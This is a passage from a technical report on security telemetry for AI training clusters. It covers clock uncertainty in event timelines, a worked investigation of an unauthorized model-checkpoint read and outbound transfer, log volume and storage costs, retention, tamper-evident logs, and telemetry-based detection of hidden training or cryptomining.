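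Network debugging needs the most accurate of these clocks. In collective operations, where GPUs exchange data in lockstep, one stalled GPU blocks its neighbors, and the timeout may appear several hops away. *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026) explains that finding the original fault depends on knowing which GPU fell behind first. Some steps in these operations take only a few microseconds. In a physical test of five nodes synchronized by NTP, Elbakoury and Sharma found that 45% of messages appeared to arrive before they were sent.

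Security work usually needs much less precision, because people sign in, jobs start and large transfers begin seconds or minutes apart. Facebook puts the precision needed to match logs between nodes at milliseconds, which well-run NTP provides. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) requires "a consistently accurate timestamp" in US federal logs but doesn't specify how accurate.

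For an investigator, checking every clock probably matters more than synchronizing some of them precisely. A cluster where every clock's offset is known to within 50 ms is easier to investigate than one where the nodes agree to 100 ns but nobody has checked the BMCs, the storage servers or the edge router.

### When timestamps can decide the order

Two timestamps from different clocks show which event came first only if they differ by more than the sum of the clocks' uncertainties. Heinzl and Nissl state this rule, which in symbols is:

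```text
A happened before B if  tB − tA > uA + uB
```

If one clock is accurate to within 5 ms and another to within 20 ms, the order of two events, one logged by each, is known only if their timestamps are more than 25 ms apart. Most log tools will sort closer events anyway, so the timeline needs a column for uncertainty.

Elbakoury and Sharma give an example of what can happen when clocks aren't synchronized. Node A sends a message that takes 50 µs to reach node B, but B's clock is 250 µs behind A's. The records show B receiving the message 200 µs before A sent it, and both timestamps look normal.

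Records from a single clock are easier to put in order, because a constant offset shifts them all equally. Their order is reliable as long as the clock never jumped backwards. Sequence numbers, such as those in Lustre's changelog, help when two records have the same timestamp.

When timestamps can't establish the order of events, an analyst can use causal links instead. The scheduler has to allocate a node before a job starts there, a program has to start before it opens a file, and a node has to send a message before another receives it. The analyst can chain these links across several machines without knowing their clock offsets.

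Events that must happen in a known order can expose bad clocks. Suppose a job's first file access has a timestamp eight seconds before the job's allocation. If the uncertainties of the two clocks add up to one second, at least one clock is less accurate than the operator believed.

A file access from the same account and node as a job doesn't prove that the job made it, because the user may have had another session open on that node. Even when the order of two events is certain, the earlier one didn't necessarily cause the later one.

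### The time of an event, its record and its arrival

A record can have three times: when the event happened, when software wrote the record, and when the SIEM received it. Buffering makes these times differ. A flow record for a 27-minute transfer may not leave the router until the transfer ends, and a scheduler may hold job records for hours while its database is down. A timeline should use the event time, but the SIEM should also keep the other two.

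Some tools mix different kinds of timestamps. Heinzl and Nissl describe an early alert system that used the detection time if it had one, otherwise the time of the report, and otherwise the time of receipt. Its designers acknowledged that this could introduce errors. A collector that does this should at least record which time it used.

The receipt time is a useful check because it comes from one clock that the node's users can't change. An event can't happen after its record arrives, so an event time later than the receipt time means the source's clock is fast (or the SIEM's is slow). A slow clock is harder to spot because it looks like slow delivery. If every node sends a short message each minute, the apparent delivery delay for a node whose clock loses 1.7 seconds a day will grow by 1.7 seconds a day.

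A slow clock can also cause a search to miss evidence. *ClusterRCA* (2025), which describes a system for locating network faults, warns that a node with a slow clock may give a failure a timestamp earlier than the start of the period being searched. The analyst should therefore extend the search at both ends by the largest known clock error, or search by time of receipt.

Several other problems produce recognizable errors:

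- **Time zones.** An error of a whole number of hours usually comes from a log in local time. In most of the United States, the hour from 1:00 to 2:00 a.m. occurred twice on November 1, 2026, so a local timestamp from that hour is ambiguous. Logs should use UTC and include the zone.
- **Atomic time.** Meta's PTP servers distribute International Atomic Time, which is 37 seconds ahead of UTC. A program that copies a network card's clock into a log without converting it will be wrong by exactly that amount.
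- **Leap seconds.** Some time services spread a leap second over many hours and others insert it at once. AWS's *Precision clock and time synchronization on your EC2 instance* advises against mixing its two kinds of source during a leap second, because they disagree until the change is complete.
- **Sampled metrics.** A change in a one-minute average could have happened at any point in the minute before its timestamp.
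- **Restarted nodes.** A node may start with a poor clock and correct it only after it reaches a time server. If the correction was 4.2 seconds forward, the analyst has to add 4.2 seconds to the records from before it. The node should therefore log the size of each correction. Kernel messages often count seconds since startup, so they also need the startup time.

### A checkpoint read outside an approved job

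In the Lustre record shown earlier, user 2114 opened a shard at 03:12:07.418 UTC on November 18, 2026. Suppose this was the first of 16,384 opens from one node, and that they triggered the rule for complete sets of shards. The user had an approved job on that node, but it ended at about the same time. The cluster lets users open SSH sessions on nodes where they have jobs and doesn't close the sessions when the jobs end.

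The storage server's clock has the largest uncertainty. It lost contact with its time server two days earlier, and its uncertainty, growing at 15 parts per million, has reached 2.6 seconds.

| Source | Event | Timestamp | Uncertainty | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login log | SSH session opens on the node | 03:11:20 | ±1 s | Whole seconds only |
| Scheduler | Approved job ends | 03:12:05 | ±1 s | Whole seconds only |
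| Storage | First shard opened | 03:12:07.4 | ±2.6 s | No time source for two days |
| Storage | Last shard opened | 03:16:47.4 | ±2.6 s | Same clock |
| GPU metrics | Last minute with activity | 03:13:00 | Up to 60 s earlier | One-minute average |
| Edge router | 2 TB transfer from the node begins | 03:19:30 | ±0.1 s | Router's clock |

The ordering rule gives the following results:

| First event | Second event | Gap | Combined uncertainty | Order |
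| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Session opens | First shard opened | 47.4 s | 3.6 s | Certain |
| Job ends | First shard opened | 2.4 s | 3.6 s | Unknown |
| Job ends | Last shard opened | 282.4 s | 3.6 s | Certain |
| Last GPU activity | First shard opened | May overlap | – | Unknown |
| Last GPU activity | Last shard opened | At least 227.4 s | 2.6 s | Certain |
| Last shard opened | Transfer begins | 162.6 s | 2.7 s | Certain |

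The user could claim that the approved job read the checkpoint, and we can't rule this out for the first shard from the clocks. But any open stamped later than 03:12:08.6 certainly came after the job ended. At a steady rate of about 59 opens a second, only the first 70 or so shards are in doubt. The other 16,300 establish that someone read the checkpoint outside the job.

The node's own logs can resolve the remaining cases. Suppose they show that the job's last process exited at 03:12:05.2 and that a Python program started in the SSH session at 03:12:06.9. The node's audit log, which covers the checkpoint directory, shows that this program made all of the opens. Both times come from the same clock, so the program started, and therefore opened every file, after the job ended, whatever the storage server's clock read. The same reasoning shows that the storage clock was at most about half a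 second fast.

The GPU readings add little to the order of events, but they show that the node's GPUs were idle for most of the time the checkpoint was being read. A job that loaded the checkpoint for evaluation would normally have started using the GPUs.

Without the storage log, the remaining sources would show a login, the end of a job and 2 TB leaving an idle node. A fabric port counter might also show 14 TB arriving at the node, but nothing would identify the checkpoint, and the node's audit log would be the only record of which files the program opened.

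If the edge record were missing, the analyst could still prove that the data was read, but not that it was stolen. Heinzl and Nissl warn against treating the absence of a record as proof that nothing happened. To rule out a transfer, the analyst would have to show that the edge records for that period were complete and covered every way out.

Even with all the sources, the order of events doesn't prove that the outgoing data came from the checkpoint. The 2 TB sent matches the size of the example model's weights, which is strong circumstantial evidence, but a flow record doesn't include the data itself.

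### Monitoring the clocks

Investigators can know the uncertainties in such a timeline only if someone saved them. Each machine should regularly report its time source, the time of its last update, its root delay and dispersion, and any sudden correction. If each node sent one 200-byte report a minute, the example cluster would produce about 590 MB a day. According to AWS's *Compare timestamps for your Linux instances*, a user whose AWS machine reads the PTP hardware clock directly has to add that clock's error bound to the one from chrony or AWS's own tool.

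These reports are still the machine's own estimates. Facebook found that ntpd could report an offset of 0.185 ms when its accuracy was generally only within 10 ms. An independent device with a satellite receiver can check the clocks on a sample of machines.

When a machine loses its time source, it may keep reporting the last offset it measured, which can look deceptively small. The signs of the loss are a growing time since the last update and rising dispersion. At 15 parts per million, dispersion grows by 54 ms an hour, so an alert set at 100 ms would trigger in just under two hours. The clock itself may drift more slowly, because the software usually keeps correcting for its last estimate of the crystal's error.

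A time server can also lose its satellite signal. Meta's servers announce when this happens, and clients switch to another server. In a cluster with only one time server, all the nodes would drift together. Their records would still agree with each other but gradually stop matching outside sources, such as badge scans or a cloud provider's logs.

A server that gives the wrong time is more dangerous than one that stops responding. NTP clients compare several servers and discard any that disagree with the rest. Mills and colleagues call these discarded servers "falsetickers". The comparison requires at least three servers, because with two the client can't tell which is wrong. Standard PTP clients choose one server and rely on it alone. Meta added a check against the others, and the client in Meta's *Simple Precision Time Protocol* (2024) can measure its offset from several servers at once.

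### Protecting the time sources

An attacker who shifts a cluster's clocks by attacking its NTP clients can confuse the timeline. According to chrony's documentation, such attacks can also break protocols that depend on accurate time, including Kerberos and TLS. The four-hour certificates in the privileged-access design also depend on accurate time, because a node whose clock is behind would accept expired certificates.

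Network Time Security, an internet standard from 2020, lets a client verify cryptographically that an NTP reply came from the right server and that nobody changed it. It can't stop someone on the path from delaying packets in one direction, which produces the same clock error as a path that is slower in one direction. That error can't exceed half the measured round-trip delay, so clients should reject replies that take unusually long.

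Authentication is less common for PTP, and Meta notes that its simplified version of PTP may not suit systems that require authentication. It is safer to keep PTP on a closed network and configure the switches to accept time messages only from known servers. The risk of unauthenticated time messages is another reason to restrict access to a management network that carries PTP.

Anyone with root access to a node can set its clock. The Linux audit system can log the system calls that do this, with an exception for the time synchronization program, which adjusts the clock constantly. A clock change by any other program should trigger an alert, although a technician may be responsible.

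An intruder with root can also write false timestamps without changing the clock. Heinzl and Nissl note that a forged sequence of times can be consistent, so the analyst has to compare it with records the intruder couldn't change, such as the storage server's log, the switch's counters and the SIEM's receipt times.

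## Deciding what to keep, for how long and at what cost

A timeline can include only the records that the operator collected and still has. In a training cluster, most of the volume comes from the operating system's audit log and the GPU metrics. Records that name a person or a file take up very little space, so the hard choices are about the audit log and the metrics.

### A volume budget for the example cluster

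The table estimates one day of telemetry from the example cluster's 2,048 nodes and 16,384 GPUs, before compression.

| Source | Assumption | Per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host audit log | 100 events per node per second, 500 bytes each | 8.85 TB |
| GPU metrics | 50 fields per GPU per second, 16 bytes each | 1.13 TB |
| Operating system messages | 5 lines per node per second, 200 bytes each | 177 GB |
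| Flow records, edge and management network | 5 per node per second, 100 bytes each | 88 GB |
| Fabric traffic totals | 20 destinations per GPU port per minute, 100 bytes each | 47 GB |
| Kubernetes audit log | 1 million events, 2 KB each | 2 GB |
| Terminal recordings and clock reports | As calculated earlier | 1.6 GB |
| Checkpoint access | 3.5 million Lustre records, 125 bytes each | 0.4 GB |
| Slurm job records | 300 jobs, 20 KB each | 6 MB |
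| Total | | 10.3 TB |

The GPU figure is based on 819,200 readings a second, each an 8-byte value with an 8-byte timestamp. The audit figure is for broad rules that log every program start and many file opens, by every account. The narrow rule shown earlier, which logs only the programs that people start, would produce about 100 MB a day. The fabric figure is for a collector that turns packet samples into totals and then discards the samples. Keeping them would add 22 TB a day at full load, even when sampling only 1 packet in 100,000.

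The last four rows add up to about 4 GB, or 0.04% of the total. They are enough to answer most questions about who ran a job or opened a checkpoint.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Daily total |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10.3 TB |
| 10 audit events per node per second | 2.3 TB |
| 200 bytes per audit event | 5.0 TB |
| GPU readings every ten seconds | 9.3 TB |
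| 300 to 600 bytes per GPU reading | 30 to 52 TB |

The audit rate matters most, and 100 events per node per second is probably high. That rate produces 17.7 billion events a day, while Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's whole supercomputing center collected about 1.8 billion records of all kinds in 24 hours, according to Lee's 2024 talk *Pass On What You Have Learned*.

An average of 200 bytes per event is also realistic. *Scaling our Observability platform beyond 100 Petabytes* (Crispin and McDiarmid, 2025) describes a log store at the database company ClickHouse that holds 100 PB in 500 trillion rows, an average of 200 bytes per row.

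The last row shows the effect of labels. According to AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch*, a reading with 10 to 15 labels, such as the node and pod names, is typically 300 to 600 bytes. Dedicated metrics stores such as Prometheus save each set of labels once and compress the readings heavily, so GPU metrics belong there rather than in a general log service.

### What the budget costs

The security company UnderDefense read Microsoft's list prices for its SIEM, Sentinel, in October 2026. Sentinel has an analytics tier, where alert rules run, and a cheaper data lake for searching older or bulkier records. The data lake rates match those in *Microsoft Sentinel data lake pricing (preview)* (Gonzalez, 2025). The table compares both tiers with AWS's log service and its cheapest archive, S3 Glacier Deep Archive. It assumes that the operator sends all 10.3 TB a day to one service and keeps it for a year, and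 that records compress six to one where the service charges for compressed data.

| Service | Ingestion rate | Ingestion per day | Storage per month, with a full year of records | Total per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel analytics tier | $2.22 per GB | $22,900 | $283,000 | $11.8 million |
| CloudWatch Logs | $0.50 per GB | $5,150 | $18,800 | $2.1 million |
| Sentinel data lake | $0.15 per GB, with processing | $1,540 | $16,300 | $0.76 million |
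| S3 Deep Archive | Request charges only | Depends on the number of files | $620 | $7,400 plus requests |

The first rate requires a commitment to pay for 10 TB every day, and without a commitment the price is $4.30 per GB.

The true price depends on the chip and the contract, but at an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the cluster's 16,384 GPUs would cost $287 million a year. Sending everything to the analytics tier would add 4.1% to that, and sending everything to the data lake would add 0.26%.

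A mixed design makes more sense. The operator could send the 4 GB of small records, the operating system messages and the flow records, about 270 GB a day in all, to the analytics tier and the rest to the data lake. At these prices, the total is about $1 million a year, or 0.36% of the cost of the GPUs. This split is close to the one Microsoft recommends, which puts identity logs and endpoint alerts in the analytics tier and high-volume network logs in the lake.

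The Sentinel data lake and CloudWatch also charge for searches, at $0.005 per GB scanned. A CloudWatch query reads every byte in the chosen logs and period, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs*. Searching a year of all telemetry once would cost about $18,800, but searching only that year's checkpoint-access records would cost less than a dollar if the operator stores them separately.

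Archive storage is cheap, but retrieving records from it adds cost and delay. Restoring one month of the example cluster's records from Deep Archive takes up to 12 hours and costs about $1,000, or up to 48 hours and about $130 at the slower rate. While the restored copy exists, the operator pays to store both it and the archive. Deep Archive also bills each file for at least 180 days of storage and an extra 40 KB of metadata, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*.

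Moving small files to an archive can cost far more than storing the data in them. If each node sent one log file a minute, the cluster would create 2.9 million files a day. Moving each day's files to Deep Archive at $0.05 per 1,000 files would cost $147, while storing their contents would cost less than $2 a month. Combining them first into files of about 1 GB would cut the cost of moving them to $0.09.

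The bill doesn't include the computing power that collection takes from the nodes. CNCF's *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a case study from November 2025, reports that halving one log collector's CPU use freed 30,000 processor cores, which implies that it had been using about 60,000.

### Ways to reduce the volume

| Method | Example | Evidence lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | Log program starts only for people, not for monitoring scripts | Everything done by the excluded accounts |
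| Deduplication | Merge 2,048 reports of one file-server fault into one record with a count | Which nodes reported it and when, unless the merged record lists them |
| Aggregation | Replace 60 one-second readings with their average | Short peaks, and the order of events within the minute |
| Sampling | Keep one event in ten | Most links in a chain of events |
| Lossless compression | Store text at a sixth of its size | None, though one damaged block can ruin many records |
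| Cheaper tiers | Move old records to a data lake or archive | None, but searches take longer and alert rules may not run |

Compression and tiered storage should come first because they keep the records intact. Since July 2026, CloudWatch can assign tiers automatically (AWS, *Amazon CloudWatch Logs announces intelligent tiering for storage*, 2026). It moves logs to cheaper storage after 30 days without access and to a still cheaper tier after 90. All logs remain searchable in the same way, but a search moves the old logs it accesses back to the most expensive tier for 30 days.

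Parallel jobs can log one event many times, and Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in the draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, advise operators to look for such repetition. Deleting duplicates requires care, because operators can check records of the same event from independent machines against each other. If a node and a storage server both log a file open, deleting the node's copy saves space but removes a way to notice tampering with the server's.

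Sampling does the most damage to an investigation. If a theft leaves five useful records (a sign-in, a job, a program start, a checkpoint open and an outbound transfer) and the pipeline keeps one record in ten at random, there is a 41% chance that at least one survives and a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. Some systems instead keep every record from one job in ten, which helps engineers who study performance but leaves security investigators with no history for the other nine.

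An operator should therefore never sample these records:

- successful and failed sign-ins, including BMC logins
- privilege changes and administrators' commands
- job records, and Kubernetes requests that open sessions or read Secrets
- checkpoint opens and uses of encryption keys
- flow records for traffic leaving the cluster
- changes to clocks, audit rules, retention periods and the logging software itself

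Guo, Licata and colleagues similarly write that cutting back the logs of administrators' privileged functions may be riskier than summarizing or discarding other events. Their draft, which NIST finalized in May 2026, also ranks the four zones of a supercomputer by logging priority, with management first, access second, and storage and computing last.

That ranking puts the storage zone too low for a training cluster, because the checkpoints are kept there. Checkpoint access records should have the same priority as those for management servers, and at 0.4 GB a day they cost almost nothing to keep. The low priority for the computing zone is easier to defend, since its broad audit log makes up most of the budget.

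CNCF reports that OpenAI samples its logs using settings that engineers can change while the system is running. This is practical at OpenAI's scale, but anyone who can edit such settings can also stop the system from keeping evidence. The pipeline should exempt the records listed above from sampling, using code that the settings cannot override, and log every change to the settings.

### How long to keep each record

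Retention should reflect how late an operator might learn of a theft. In the Ding case, a one-year limit would have erased the first seven months of evidence. One possible schedule for the example cluster is:

| Records | Searchable | Retrievable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-ins, privileges, jobs, Kubernetes requests, checkpoint access, key use | 2 years | As long as the model is worth stealing |
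| Flow records, edge and management network | 1 year | 3 years |
| Operating system messages | 90 days | 1 year |
| Host audit log | 30 days | 1 year |
| GPU metrics, every second | 14 days | One-minute averages for 1 year |

The data in the first row amounts to 4 GB a day, so keeping it in the most expensive tier for two years costs only about $260 a month for storage beyond the free 90 days. The one-minute GPU averages take up 19 GB a day.

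Anyone who suspects an incident should be able to suspend deletion immediately. One-second metrics kept for fourteen days can expire while staff are still deciding whether an alert is real. Terminal recordings need their own retention schedule because of the privacy limits discussed earlier.

### How Livermore and Los Alamos do it

Livermore and Los Alamos, two of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, have published more about their logging than most AI developers. Elastic, which sells Livermore its search software, says the laboratory collects Linux audit logs, vulnerability scans, and records from web servers, switches, routers and firewalls. Government rules require Livermore to be able to search up to two years of data. A September 2023 diagram in Lee's *Monitoring HPC Security at LLNL* (2024) shows recent records on about 112 TB of fast flash drives and older ones on about 2 PB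 of hard disks.

Livermore moved much of this work to Elastic from Splunk, a rival product. Lee timed the same query on both, a count of records by source:

| Period | Records | Splunk | Elastic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 50 million | 2.2 minutes | About 2 seconds |
| 24 hours | 1.8 billion | 38 minutes | About 10 seconds |
| 7 days | 14 billion | 2.9 hours | About 20 seconds |

At nearly three hours a query, an analyst can test only a few ideas in a day. But counting is easy for a search engine, and these times don't measure how quickly either product finds a phrase inside the records. Lee gave the figures at an event for Elastic's public-sector customers, where he also said that operational monitoring was worse than with Splunk. Two months later he said the promised speed gains had in reality been "a bit mixed".

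In the later talk, Lee gave the example of a problem with audit logs. Searching one day took 1.25 seconds, a week took 20 seconds and about ten weeks took 42 seconds. Long searches matter for this kind of problem because a single day can show an unusual volume of audit records, but not when the change began.

Livermore kept using Splunk after its El Capitan supercomputer arrived. Shoga, LeGendre and colleagues report in *Large-Scale Monitoring* that Livermore's collectors sent data through the transport programs Kafka and Logstash to both Elastic and Splunk. They put the staffing at one to two full-time positions a year.

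Los Alamos redesigned its monitoring system in 2016 for Trinity, a supercomputer with about 20,000 nodes. Until then, each cluster had a single monitoring server. Sanchez, Bonnie and colleagues report in *Design and Implementation of a Scalable HPC Monitoring System* that these servers often dropped data at high volumes, and that restarting a cluster could stop real-time monitoring. Because a restart may follow an attack, it is a bad time to lose records.

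The new design used a message broker, which receives each record once and holds it in queues for every program that needs it, so a slow search engine doesn't delay the alerts. Four servers handled the load and two were spares. Each could hold at least an hour of data in memory, a day in flash storage and two weeks on disk.

Sanchez and colleagues expected Trinity to produce 15 TB of metrics a day but only about 1 GB of log messages. (They give a total of 2 × 10^15 readings a day, but their own sums come to about 2 × 10^12.) In the example budget, the audit log is larger than the metrics, so the ratio of logs to metrics depends on what an operator chooses to collect.

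By 2024, Los Alamos had separate monitoring servers for each cluster, the file systems, the network and the building's facilities, all of which sent data to a broker and then to Splunk. *Managing HPC Security at LANL using Splunk and Nessus* (Shrader, 2024) describes a security panel that operators watch around the clock. It shows failed logins, logins by invalid users and illegal attempts to gain privileges only when they exceed set thresholds, so it is empty most of the time. Having operators watch the panel frees the security specialists for harder work.

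### Newer figures from OpenAI

OpenAI processes more than 9 PB of logs a day, nearly 900 times the example budget. The figure covers the whole company, including ChatGPT, so it is of little use for estimating the volume from training clusters alone. ClickHouse (2025) reported in June that OpenAI's volume was growing by more than 20% a month, which would multiply it about ninefold in a year.

At the lowest list rate for Sentinel's analytics tier, about $2.05 per GB, ingesting 9 PB a day would cost about $18 million daily, and even the data lake would cost about $1.35 million. These prices would be a strong reason to build a private system, as OpenAI has done with open-source components. OpenAI's observability team has grown to 16 engineers, so a private system is expensive to staff too.

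### Where the pipeline loses records

Buffers are the first defense against a central logging outage, and their size determines how long a node can store events until logging resumes. In the example budget, each node produces 50 KB of audit events a second, so a 10 GB buffer on a local disk would last 55 hours. Some nodes have no disk and load their operating system over the network. They must buffer in memory, where 256 MB would last 85 minutes, and they lose the whole buffer if they restart during the outage. Guo, Licata and colleagues single out diskless nodes as a reason to respond quickly when central logging fails.

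After a one-hour outage, the example cluster's nodes would hold 369 GB of unsent audit events. If the central system can handle one and a half times the normal flow, it would need two hours to catch up. An alert rule that checks only events that occurred in the last 15 minutes would miss most of this backlog, so such rules should select events by when they were received.

Overloaded collectors lose records even when the network is working. At OpenAI, the busiest machines limited the processor time of their logging software, which then dropped logs. An engineer found that the collector, Fluent Bit, checked a file's size after every line a program wrote. Changing one line of its configuration made it check at intervals instead, as often as once a second for the programs that wrote the most. This halved its processor use and removed the largest source of dropped logs.

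Crispin and McDiarmid ran into a similar limit at ClickHouse, where converting records between formats used too much processor time. After replacing that part of the pipeline, they handled 20 times as many events with less than a tenth of the processor time.

In both cases the losses aren't random, because machines drop the most records when they are busiest. Security records should have their own queue and reserved processor time, so that a training program printing thousands of lines can't crowd out the record of a sign-in. They take up so little space that a small separate buffer would hold them through a long outage.

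A changed format can do as much harm as an outage. A software update might rename the field "user" to "user_name". Records keep arriving at the usual rate, but the SIEM no longer finds a user in them, and rules that depend on that field stop matching. Operators can limit the damage by keeping the original text of each record beside the processed version. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns in its August 2026 guidance against letting a SIEM's processed copy become the only lasting one, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.

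### Finding a silent source

Machines that have never sent logs won't show up in a log search, so the check for them has to start from a list of the sources that should exist, such as the scheduler's node list combined with the inventory of switches, BMCs and storage servers.

```sql
SELECT e.source, e.log_type, MAX(r.received_at) AS last_seen
FROM expected_sources AS e
LEFT JOIN received_records AS r
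  ON  r.source = e.source
  AND r.log_type = e.log_type
WHERE e.in_service
GROUP BY e.source, e.log_type
HAVING MAX(r.received_at) IS NULL
    OR MAX(r.received_at) < CURRENT_TIMESTAMP - INTERVAL '10 minutes';
```

The query treats each type of log separately, because a node may keep sending kernel messages after its audit log has stopped. The in_service condition leaves out nodes under repair. Some logs normally have few records, such as sign-ins on a compute node that nobody uses, so each source should also send a small test record every few minutes.

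Other checks find partial losses. If each source numbers its records, a gap in the numbers means some are missing. If the collector, the broker and the SIEM each count the records they handle, a difference between two counts shows where the loss occurred. The share of records with an empty user field should stay roughly constant, and a jump after an update usually means the update changed the record format.

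Alarms on log volume need a lower limit as well as an upper one. They should compare each source with its own history, since the cluster's total would barely change if one storage server stopped logging. When many sources stop sending logs at once, the most likely cause is a collector or network fault. If a single node stops, it may have crashed, which the scheduler can usually confirm. A node that keeps running jobs after its logs stop needs prompt attention.

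### Protecting stored logs

The usual protections each cover a different weakness, and the first is separate credentials. Nodes can add records but not read, change or delete them, and the log store is in an account that the cluster's administrators can't enter. An intruder who takes over the whole cluster then can't reach the records the cluster has already sent, unless one person administers both systems or the same stolen login works on both.

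Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions for a set period. S3 Object Lock has a governance mode, which some privileged users can override, and a compliance mode, in which nobody can shorten the retention period. Even in compliance mode, closing the AWS account eventually deletes the data, so very few people should be able to close it. The lock also covers data logged by mistake. If a program prints passwords or private messages into a locked log, the operator can't remove them early and has to keep paying to store them.

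Someone can destroy evidence less noticeably by shortening the retention period, because the system then deletes the records itself. According to UnderDefense, Microsoft waits 30 days after such a change in Sentinel before it removes data, which leaves time to reverse the change if it triggers an alert.

A hash chain makes changes visible. The software computes a hash from each record together with the previous hash:

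```text
hash 1 = H(starting value, record 1)
hash 2 = H(hash 1, record 2)
hash 3 = H(hash 2, record 3)
```

If someone alters record 1, hash 1 no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But an intruder who controls the log store could alter the record and recompute the whole chain. The operator therefore has to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the intruder can't reach, such as write-once storage in another account. If the operator did this every minute, each 32-byte hash would protect about 12 million more of the example cluster's audit events. The intruder could still rewrite or delete any records added after the last copy.

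Hash chains also conflict with some of the savings described above, because deleting or merging records later breaks the chain just as tampering does. An operator who plans to thin old logs should build a separate chain for each day and each type of record, so that deleting a whole day of host audit events leaves the checkpoint-access chain intact.

A valid chain shows that nobody changed the records after the software hashed them, but not that they were true when they arrived or that the source logged everything. If a compromised node sends false entries, the chain will still be valid.

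## Detecting misuse from patterns of resource use

Most of the alert rules described so far flag events that should never happen, such as a busy GPU with no job or an unapproved account opening half a checkpoint. Someone who mines cryptocurrency inside an approved job triggers none of them. To detect this, an operator has to use the job's power, memory and network use to infer what kind of work it is doing and whether that work belongs there.

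This involves three separate tasks.

| Task | Question | Data needed | Common failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload classification | Is this job training, inference, mining or something else? | Labeled examples of each kind | Puts an unfamiliar program into a familiar class |
| Anomaly detection | Is this job unusual for this user or project? | A history of normal use | Flags new research, and accepts misuse that was already in the history |
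| Declaration checking | Does the job match its stated purpose? | A specific declaration | A vague declaration covers almost anything |

None of these tasks identifies misuse directly. Training is the purpose of a training cluster, but it may break the rules on GPUs that a customer rented for inference.

### From readings to an alert

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that decides whether a GPU is training a model. Their work illustrates most of the steps:

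1. Collect readings. They read nine GPU counters once a second, including utilization, memory, power and PCIe traffic.
2. Cut the readings into time windows. Each window lasts 30 seconds, and a new one starts every 15 seconds.
3. Turn each window into features, the numbers that the model compares. Thirteen statistics for each counter, such as the mean and the range, give 117. Another 49 mostly describe changes over time, such as how regularly the power rises and falls.
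4. Attach labels. Rahman and Tajdari ran every workload themselves, so they knew the right answer for each window.
5. Fit a model. They used a random forest, in which 400 decision trees each apply a series of tests to the features and then vote.
6. Choose a threshold. The forest gives a probability that the GPU is training. A regulator looking for hidden training might set a low threshold, while a cloud provider might set a higher one to avoid bothering customers.

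An operator would add features from other records, such as the timing of fabric traffic, the number of GPUs and the project's past jobs. The last step is human review. The reviewer needs the job record, the saved script and the container digest along with the score, because a probability of 0.93 is not enough on its own to accuse anyone.

The method works because training includes steps that inference doesn't. Both run data forward through the model, but training then calculates the gradients in a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and updates the weights.

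### Telling training from other work

Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, published scheduler, processor and file-system logs from a research cluster and listed finding policy violations as one possible use of such data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used 3,430 labeled jobs from that dataset to test whether software could identify which of 26 neural network designs a job was training. They took one minute of readings from each GPU. The best method reduced that minute to 28 numbers describing how seven readings varied together, then used a random forest to identify the design, and was right 93% of the time. When the readings came from the first minute of a job, no method exceeded 84%, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data.

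The 93% may be too high. Tang and colleagues split about 18,000 GPU records between training and testing but don't say whether they kept each job's records in the same set. A job on several GPUs produces several similar records, so if some were used for training and others for testing, the model could have scored well by recognizing jobs it had been trained on.

Rahman and Tajdari avoided this problem by keeping all windows from a run on the same side of the split. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate, detecting 98.9% of windows from training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. Other runs of the same program could still be in the classifier's training data, so they also tested it with whole programs left out. Accuracy on ordinary workloads then averaged 97.6%. When they left out a whole GPU model, accuracy was at least 99.4%. But they never used more than eight GPUs in one server,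 so the results are weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on a job like alee's on 64 nodes.

The GPU counters also pass through software that an intruder or a dishonest operator may control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. All the recordings came from one GPU, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier would work on another.

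*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from a whole facility's power draw. In a large run, the GPUs all compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the facility's power rises and falls at that rate. The rate drifts, and the method tracks it. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a metrics store that collects power once a minute would miss the pattern. Other regular loads, such as large batches of inference, could also trigger the alarm.

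### Cryptomining

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-known theft of computing time. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) cites a 2014 case in which researchers mined digital currency on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer. Copos and Peisert measured the power use of a 36-node rack and tried to identify which of 12 scientific benchmark programs was running, so that any job resembling none of them could be flagged. For some programs, precision (the share of alerts that were right) reached 97% and recall (the share of cases found) reached 95%, even with other jobs on the rack. However, they ran each program 50 times with the same input, and real research jobs vary much more.

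Other researchers have tried to detect cryptomining itself. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) uses a processor's hardware performance counters (the "HPC" in its title). According to Rahman and Tajdari, the paper predicts that miners could avoid detection by slowing down, though they would lose some profit. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) compares three configurations of one mining program with a graphics program, a benchmark and a video game, all on one consumer GPU. This sample is too small to set a detection threshold for a cluster.

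On a training cluster, edge flow records and the node's process log are probably better evidence of cryptocurrency mining than resource use. Most miners regularly report their results to an outside server, so these records can confirm a suspicion much faster than another hour of GPU readings.

The table compares the main classification tests.

| Test | Score | Overlap between training and test data |
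| --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues | 93% accuracy | Same cluster, possibly the same jobs |
| Copos and Peisert | Up to 97% precision | Same rack, programs and inputs |
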